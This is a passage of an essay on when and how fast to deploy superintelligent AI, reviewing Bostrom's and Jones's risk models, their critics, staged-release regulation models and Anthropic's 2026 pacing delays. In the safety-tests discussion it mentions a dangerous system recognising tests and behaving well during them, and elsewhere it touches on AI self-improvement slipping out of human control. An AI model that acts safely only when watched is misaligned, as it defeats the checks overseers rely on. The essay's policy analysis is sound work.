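| 50 per cent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90 per cent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The paper gives 14.3 years where this table has 31. A LessWrong reader who rebuilt the model noticed the mistake, and Bostrom's formula produces the corrected figure.

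With the 3 per cent discount, some of these waits become much longer. For a starting risk of 50 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If life after the launch is assumed to be twice as good as life now, the best choice is again to launch at once.

In a more elaborate version, safety research speeds up once a finished system exists, because researchers can study the system itself. In one scenario they cut the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for nearly four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. For a starting risk of 20 or 50 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is when the fast progress ends. Hence Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly and pausing just before full deployment. The advice follows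 if finished systems are so much easier to make safe, but the rates are Bostrom's assumptions.

Bostrom also adds safety tests, so the launch decision can depend on their results. In one scenario, the tests double the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and reduce the risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly increase the average risk, because systems that keep passing are launched sooner. The tests are useful in both cases, but only because riskier systems are more likely to fail them. If a dangerous system recognised the tests and behaved well during them, it would be launched sooner even though it was no safer.

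The best date also varies from person to person. By the simplified rule, with a starting risk of 50 per cent and *r* = 0.2, someone with 60 years left should want to wait about nine years, while someone with six years left should want to wait only about six months. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off, who include many old and sick people, would usually favour an earlier launch.

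### Growth against extinction

Bostrom's high limits depend on much longer lives. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), begins with a different benefit, faster economic growth. In its simplest model, each year that people use AI increases consumption by 10 per cent but also carries a fixed chance of human extinction.

To compare the two, Jones needs a dollar value for life. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. A 1 per cent risk of extinction is then as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain, so it makes sense to use the AI. A 2 per cent risk is as bad as losing 12 per cent, which is more than the gain, so it makes sense not to use the AI at all.

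With the 1 per cent risk, people should eventually stop, because life becomes more valuable to them as they get richer. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma).

If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is then 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. This value reaches 10 when *c* is e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that period is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

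If γ is 2, welfare is 7 − 1/*c*. It is 6 today and could never exceed 7, even with infinite wealth. The value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 per cent. People should therefore stop after 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of about 4 per cent. Changing γ from 1 to 2 reduces the acceptable risk about eightfold.

In Jones's second model, people face a single risk of extinction when they adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

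| γ | AI raises growth to 10 per cent | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 2 | 4.9 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 3 | 1.9 per cent | 26.5 per cent |

Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 per cent when γ is 2. Longer life makes much more difference, because extra years do not lose value the way extra wealth does in this model. Although their headline figures differ, Jones and Bostrom both find that large risks can be worth taking if AI would greatly extend life. Jones also finds that wealth alone seldom justifies such risks. Someone who doubts that a superintelligence would produce radical medical advances has good reason to reject the high limits on acceptable risk.

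### Inputs that nobody has measured

Nobody has launched a superintelligence before, so *P* can't come from a record of past outcomes, the way a surgical death rate can. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 per cent, and read a survey as suggesting that the median AI researcher would say 5 to 10 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), consider disaster almost certain. With *r* = 0.2, the simplified rule gives no wait for a risk of 5 per cent, about 5 years for 33 per cent and about 11 years for 95 per cent.

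People even disagree about what would happen if a superintelligence did not share human aims. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) argues that a wealth-seeking superintelligence might spare people because they could flee to rival AIs or because their work would be worth taxing. This assumes that human work would still be worth something to it, which is far from obvious.

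The rate of safety progress, *r*, is at least as uncertain and gets less attention. Researchers can count how often a model misbehaves in a test, but they can't infer from this how much a year of research has reduced the chance of catastrophe from a system that doesn't exist yet. Jones calls the yearly risks in his first model "completely made up". Bostrom tries a wide range of values and advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

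A calculation can also contain errors, as the physicists' calculation might have in 1942. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to allow for pauses, and later corrected a coding error that had hidden some cases in which a pause was best.

### Whether future generations count

The simplified rule can also include future generations. If the aim is for humanity to survive, the danger in waiting is that something else destroys it first, so *m* becomes the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, with *r* = 0.2 as before, the risk at which to launch falls from 11 per cent to 0.5 per cent. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the wait grows from 7.5 years to 23. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that extinction risk works like a discount on the future. If other dangers had a 1 per cent chance of ending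 humanity each year, its expected future would be a century, and there would be less to protect from AI.

Even a little concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. One LessWrong commenter took Bostrom's case of a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, where the best wait for people now alive is eight months. The commenter calculated that if those people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future people, they could wait 11 years.

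When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk rises to about 90 per cent if AI halves the death rate, because every later generation would also live longer. But his model only compares adopting the AI with never adopting it. If people could wait a few decades for a safer system, most future generations would still live longer.

Bostrom is not committed to leaving them out. He replied to critics that he would not endorse this view all things considered, but that it might deserve some weight alongside others. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but the paper's striking comparisons with surgery will probably reach more people than its qualifications.

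Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that this lets Bostrom disown conclusions that his paper will nevertheless encourage. He makes two further objections. The first is that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. The second is that he expects ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI disaster for a chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess about public opinion that a survey could test.

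The other objection is about consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, and if it fails, nobody else dies. Häggström accepts that asking everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that an analysis can inform a choice no matter who makes it. That is true, but a government could not justify imposing the risk just by showing that taking it would increase average life expectancy.

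An average also doesn't show who dies. In Bostrom's first calculation, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Most people would consider the certain killing monstrous, but the gamble is arguably worse, since it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Jones acknowledges that his model has the same equivalence and that many people would want stricter limits on extinction risk.

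### Whether rushing would secure the benefits

Yudkowsky and Soares also want the benefits, and would think it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They argue in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that rushing would lose those benefits. Rushing wouldn't save the people who would die during a delay, they write, because a superintelligence launched too soon "kills exactly the same people". They call the choice between now and never a false one.

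This disagreement with Bostrom is mostly about the inputs to his model. With a 99 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the model gives a wait of 35 years, or 97 years with the 3 per cent discount. If the risk never falls, the best choice is never to launch.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest other ways to help people who are dying now, including gene therapy, cancer vaccines, narrow AI for medical research, and preserving the brains of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. In the simplified rule, these would reduce *m*. If medicine halved the death rate, the wait at *r* = 0.2 would grow from 7.5 to about 11 years. Preserving brains would have the same effect if half of those who died could later be revived. Bostrom agrees that progress in medicine or preservation would justify waiting longer, but notes that hardly anyone has signed up for preservation. Nobody knows whether revival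 is possible, so preservation is a weak reason to expect a delay to do little harm.

Bostrom's better reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide ban on work towards superintelligence, is that a real pause could push the work into secret military programmes or less careful countries, or become permanent. Computer chips might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance dangerously fast when it ended. His formulas leave out all of these problems, which is one reason he says the formulas alone do not support any particular policy.

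### Whether anyone can foresee the outcome

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) thinks no one can make such forecasts. He argues that nobody foresaw that printing would help bring about the scientific revolution or the religious wars, and that people were right to adopt it. Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario for AI, including extinction, is unlikely. He adds that the calm of recent decades is ending anyway, that China might take the lead if America waited, and that "we should take the plunge".

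Alexander replied that ignorance is not evidence of safety. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what to expect, and that would be a reason to worry. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want would not reduce the chance that they kill everyone to 1 per cent, because those possibilities need not be equally likely.

History does not settle the matter either. None of the hundred or so major inventions so far has destroyed humanity, which suggests a low risk, but by Alexander's count a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times. Even if AI belonged with the inventions, the rule of three would only put the risk below about 3 per cent. In Jones's second model, a 3 per cent risk is low enough to justify faster growth if γ is 2 but too high if γ is 3. The record of inventions is also weaker evidence than it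 looks, because we could not have observed one that killed everyone.

Alexander is right about this, and Cowen does not follow his own advice consistently, since he forecasts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. Alexander's suggestion that total uncertainty means a probability of 50 per cent also has a problem, because three mutually exclusive outcomes cannot each have a 50 per cent chance.

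Cowen's stronger point is that no safe, unchanging alternative exists. Bostrom makes the same point with the heart patient. But it does not justify haste, because a patient who needs an operation may still do better by waiting for a safer one.

### Using guesses

Even guesses help identify which mistakes would matter most. The table compares launching at once with waiting 7.5 years, under different assumptions about the starting risk and the rate of progress. Each figure is the chance that a typical person alive today survives to see a successful launch.

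| Starting risk | *r* | Launch now | Wait 7.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.2 | 95 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 0.02 | 50 per cent | 47 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 0.2 | 50 per cent | 74 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 0.2 | 5 per cent | 65 per cent |

Waiting is the wrong choice in the first two rows, but it lowers the chance by at most 13 percentage points. Launching at once is the wrong choice in the other two rows, where it lowers the chance by 24 and 60 points. Someone who thinks all four rows are equally likely should therefore wait, even without counting future generations, but someone nearly certain that the first row is right should launch.

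The exact date matters less. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and *r* = 0.2, waiting 4 or 12 years instead of 7.5 reduces the chance by only three or four percentage points, so it would be a waste of effort to argue over whether to wait seven years or nine.

Under this rule, a pause helps people now alive only if *r* is greater than *m*(1 − *P*)/*P*. Research needs to remove only about 2.5 per cent of the remaining risk each year if the risk is 50 per cent, but about a fifth if it is 10 per cent. Anyone who proposes a pause should therefore explain what researchers would do during it and why that would make the launch safer.

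Extra spending on safety research might help more than a better choice of date. If it doubled *r* from 0.1 to 0.2, the best achievable chance in the 50 per cent case would rise from 64 to 74 per cent, and the wait would be shorter. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, starts from what the United States effectively spent to fight Covid-19. His earlier paper uses a value of about $10 million for an American life, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death would be worth about $100,000 to each person. At that value, even a pessimistic guess about how much safety research can achieve would justify a great deal of it.

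## How fast to deploy while still learning

Bostrom's calculation treats the launch as a single event, but most technologies spread over years, and people learn about them during that time. Several economists have modelled how quickly to release a technology whose dangers are still becoming clear. Their answers differ, mainly because they make different assumptions about where knowledge of the dangers comes from.

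### Waiting for the odds to improve

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) imagine an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning it turns out to have very harmful uses. Society learns whether this will happen simply as time passes. If the disaster comes, some industries that have already switched cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

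In this model, no news is good news. Suppose people start out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology causes its disaster after 20 years on average. After *t* years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous is

0.2e^(−0.05*t*) / (0.8 + 0.2e^(−0.05*t*)).

An industry should switch once its yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck, so the industries that would do the least damage should switch first. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, half of the industries that have switched get stuck, and the damage ranges from one to five times what an industry produces. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and people discount the future at 4 per cent. Their formula gives these results for two versions of the new technology.

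| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Industries using it, if it improves by 2.6 per cent a year | If it improves by 3.8 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 per cent | None | Under 1 per cent |
| 20 | 8 per cent | 3 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 30 | 5 per cent | 29 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 40 | 3 per cent | 78 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 50 | 2 per cent | All | 58 per cent |
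| 60 | 1 per cent | All | All |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. The better technology, whose power grows faster, takes almost 60 years to reach every industry, compared with about 40 for the slower one. It takes longer because damage grows along with the technology's power. If damage grows at a rate *g* and lasts for ever, its present value is 1/(0.04 − *g*) times the first year's damage. This multiple is 71 for the slower technology and 500 for the faster one. Adoption of the faster technology starts earlier, because it becomes worth using sooner, but soon falls behind.

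This result is fragile because it depends on a growth rate close to the discount rate and on damage that rises in proportion to usefulness. The second assumption suits an AI that finds flaws in software, since attackers and defenders use the same skill, but it is much less suited to an AI that translates novels. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if regulation could prevent misuse.

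Acemoglu and Lensman's argument about companies is stronger. A company bears only part of the damage it causes, so it will usually adopt the technology too early. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order, because one that does great harm to others can still be very profitable. They suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

### Learning only from use

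In the slower case above, no industry uses the technology for the first 18 years, yet people become steadily more confident that it is safe. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and assumes instead that regulators discover a harm only when people use the technology. If the technology is harmful, the chance that regulators find out in the first of the model's two periods equals the share of people using it, so releasing it to everyone would settle whether it is harmful.

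The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the best share of people to include in the first period, according to Gans's model. Full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but does damage of 4 if the technology is harmful. The second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first. The rows for learning from time assume a 60 per cent chance of discovering a harm in the first period, however many people use the technology.

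| Source of knowledge | Chance of harm | Release can be reversed | Release cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 20 per cent | 100 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Use | 27 per cent | 100 per cent | 45 per cent |
| Time | 20 per cent | 100 per cent | None |
| Time | 27 per cent | None | None |
| No learning | 20 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| No learning | 27 per cent | None | None |

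When the chance of harm is 27 per cent, full use in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.27 × 4 = −0.08. But there is a 73 per cent chance of learning that the technology is safe, and a safe second period adds 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.66 on average. If people can reverse the release, the small expected loss is worth accepting. In this example it remains so until the chance of harm reaches 39 per cent. (Gans's 2024 draft has a sign error in the formula for this limit.)

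If nobody can reverse the release, learning from use favours a compromise. For a chance of harm *p* in this range, the best share is

1/2 + (1 − 4*p*)/(5.4*p*).

An optimist who would otherwise have released the technology to everyone withholds it from some people, and a mild pessimist who would otherwise have released it to no one tries it on some people.

The disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman is about whether knowledge comes from use or with time, as shown in the fourth column. For the same benefit and damage, with a 20 per cent chance of harm and no way back, the best first step is to include 69 per cent of people if knowledge comes from use, and nobody if it comes with time.

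Real technologies seldom fit either assumption exactly. Users complained about flattery within days of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and they could not have done so if the update had been held back. Lung cancer from smoking appeared only after people had taken up smoking and decades had passed. Gans thinks learning in the lab works best for products that behave the same way in tests as in ordinary life, as many drugs do. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product, as students may when they can use AI for their assignments.

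Gans's model also exaggerates how much can be learned from a large release, because it makes detection proportional to the share of people using the technology. As the pilot example showed, detection depends on the number of users, and a few tens of thousands may be enough. If a small group of users provides nearly as much information as the whole population would, the argument supports early use but not widespread use.

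### A trial, then a decision

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow for small trials that teach a lot. In their model, a trial on *n* users produces useful information with probability

(*n*/*k*)^*a*,

where *k* is the number of users who would make it certain and *a* is less than 1. If *k* is a million and *a* is one half, a trial on 10,000 people has a 10 per cent chance of being informative, and one on 250,000 people has a 50 per cent chance. The first users therefore teach the most per person.

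The developer and the regulator both see the results, and either can then withdraw the product. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that regulators should approve a product at once if they expect little harm, and otherwise require a trial of a set size and use its results to approve or ban the product. The best trial size depends on the ratio of the value of a better-informed decision to the expected harm from adding another person to the trial. When *a* is one half, doubling this ratio quadruples the best trial size, up to the limit *k*.

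Economists usually recommend taxing a harmful product or making its maker pay for the damage. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that these measures fail when developers and regulators sincerely disagree about the danger. A developer who expects no damage will not worry about paying for it, and a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds what it owns. A tax could correct for developers' optimism, but it would have to be higher for optimists, so developers would pretend to be worried. Unlike these measures, a compulsory trial works whatever the developer believes.

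In the model, trials have no role if a release cannot be reversed. Regulators then approve or forbid the product based on whether they expect it to do more good than harm. That conclusion is too strong, because releasing the product to a few people can inform the decision about everyone else, even if its effects on those few cannot be undone.

Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their work, many people thought it implausible that a company would restrict a product to learn about its risks to society. They now cite Project Glasswing as an example of a company doing so. Glasswing fits only loosely, because its partners were a poor sample for learning about misuse.

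### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning from waiting. In its model, a company decides in each period how far to expand a technology and can never scale it back. The company learns at least as much as the regulator and keeps some of what it learns private. It also cares less than society does about the harm, or gains more from success.

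Another invented example shows what holding back for one period can be worth. Let full release be worth +10 to society in each period if the technology is safe and −30 if it is harmful, and let the chance of harm be 20 per cent. The expected value of full release is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 a period, or 4 over two periods. Now suppose that society holds the technology back for the first period and discovers any harm with probability *w* before the second. The expected value is

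0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − *w*) × 30 = 2 + 6*w*.

If waiting is certain to reveal a harm, this comes to 8, so holding back adds 4. If *w* is below one third, holding back makes the outcome worse.

A partial release can be better than either waiting or releasing to everyone. Suppose waiting alone has a 30 per cent chance of revealing a harm, and giving the technology to 10 per cent of users raises that chance to 80 per cent.

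| Share released in the first period | Value in the first period | Expected value in the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 10 per cent | 0.2 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Everyone | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The regulator should therefore cap the release at 10 per cent in the first period. If no harm turns up, it lifts the cap; otherwise, the cap stays. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this kind of rule an adaptive speed limit. The regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives, and the company can expand as slowly as it likes and pays no tax below the cap.

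Their main theorem is that no other system of taxes or limits guarantees society a better result in the worst case. The worst case is the worst result across every way the company might learn and every degree to which it might undervalue harm or overvalue success.

The proof begins with a company that knows nothing more than the regulator. In that case, no rule can do better than the pace the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself. This is therefore the most any rule can guarantee, and the regulator sets the cap at that pace. Koh and Sanguanmoo then show that a company's private knowledge never makes the result worse on average. The company may expand more slowly than the cap allows, but only because it has learned something bad or wants to be able to stop if it does. Since the company is more eager than society to expand, society also gains from its caution. In the example,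 a company that bears a third of the harm would value full release at +10 if the technology is safe and −10 if it is harmful. Looking at one period alone, the company would stop when the chance of harm passed 50 per cent, whereas society would stop at 25 per cent.

They also prove that, under mild conditions, this is the only rule that both provides that guarantee and never gives a regulator a reason to abandon it later. If a regulator had such a reason, a company might ignore the rule or time its expansion to get the rule changed.

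A tax without a hard limit can fail badly. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a company that learns about a technology only by developing it further. The worst case for society is a danger that stays invisible until it arrives all at once. Each stage without a disaster makes the company just confident enough to continue, even though society would prefer it to stop. There is no limit to how bad the result can be.

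The policy with the best worst-case outcome may be far from the best on average. A company with good private evidence that its product is safe still has to wait at the cap until the regulator is convinced, and society goes without the benefits in the meantime. The theorem also doesn't determine how high the cap should be, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how to enforce it. For AI, regulators would also have to choose what to cap, such as the number of users, the computing power used in training or the model's abilities.

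### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a leading model before using it in their own AI research. AI already helps to build its successors, and the worry is that this could accelerate until people lose control of it. Amodei described the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Mowshowitz (2026) lists it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as one of five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a slower pace at the frontier.

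Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. It has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and is moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

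Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that neither wait would delay superintelligence by much. They used a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Measure | Who would follow it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | Anthropic, as an experiment | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait after each new model | All leading companies, under Amodei's proposal | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

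The waits achieve so little in the model because researchers keep using the previous AI, which is only slightly worse. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but 126 days is about a third of a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticizes the 14-day wait. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability, so waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days.

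These estimates come from a speculative model, and they measure only how much time the delays add. The value of a delay also depends on what people learn during it. Bostrom thinks a pause is most useful after training, when researchers can study the finished model. Mythos 5's worst behaviour in Anthropic's own incidents developed within a day or two, so two weeks is long enough to look for that kind of failure, but too short to show how people come to depend on a model over months.

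A fixed wait also lasts just as long after alarming test results as after reassuring ones, so it lacks the most useful feature of Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule. Following Amodei's other principles could produce the evidence needed to vary the limit. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

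### If rivals do not slow down

A company that delays a dangerous technology can postpone its arrival by no more than the company's lead over its nearest rival. If Anthropic is four weeks ahead and waits six, the technology arrives only four weeks later, from the rival. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He therefore considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice.

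Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. They might all prefer that everyone slow down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes this pressure on companies and countries and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

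In the example with the 10 per cent cap, the better choice depends on what rivals do. The cap is worth 6.5 if rivals hold back too, compared with 4 for immediate release. Suppose that if they don't, society gets the result of immediate release anyway and also loses 1 by falling behind. The cap is then worthwhile if the chance that rivals will hold back exceeds about 28 per cent. If falling behind means losing 5, the chance has to exceed about two thirds. People who consider an authoritarian lead in AI nearly as bad as a disaster will therefore demand strong assurance that rivals will hold back before slowing down themselves.

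Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, concludes that countries will probably have to agree on a slowdown. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and resume it as slowly as competition allowed if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic has nevertheless suggested a mechanism for a joint slowdown, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the company said the leading laboratories would have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he doubted Anthropic's call was genuine.

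Lifland's objection is strong if making AI safe takes many years. But a short delay can still be worthwhile if it gives a company time to fix known faults, because its customers will be safer even if the race continues.

### Preparing to act later

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid strict rules for now and build up their ability to regulate AI later, because officials are bad at predicting technology and slow to correct rules that turn out to be wrong. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model that the bill would not have covered, since the final training run of the system behind it apparently cost less than $6 million.

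Winter and Bullock use the word "radical" to describe the effort they want, which is almost unlimited. Governments would require AI companies to report test results and security measures, have auditors check the reports, and protect employees who warn of danger. Governments would also hire their own experts and write rules that take effect only when a specified warning sign appears. Winter and Bullock believe this would hardly slow innovation. They say that under a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have sent the government an email every few months.

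They want to start now because it takes years to recruit experts and set up secure ways of sharing information. A government that waited until the danger was obvious would act too late. Starting early is a practical answer to Collingridge's dilemma because it makes later control easier without requiring anyone to predict what will go wrong.

It would also make a speed limit work better, because a regulator can revise a cap only based on what it knows. In the earlier example, suppose the regulator could not interpret the evidence from the first 10 per cent of users and still missed 70 per cent of harms. The value of the cap would fall from 6.5 to 3.8, slightly less than the value of releasing the technology to everyone at once.

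Winter and Bullock oppose stricter limits partly because research would continue in authoritarian countries. That objection hardly applies to their own measures, which a country can adopt without putting its companies far behind. But acting later may not help, because no government can recall a model once outsiders have copied its files, and the harm may spread faster than officials can respond. Governments therefore also need the legal power to hold back a release before they are sure it is dangerous.
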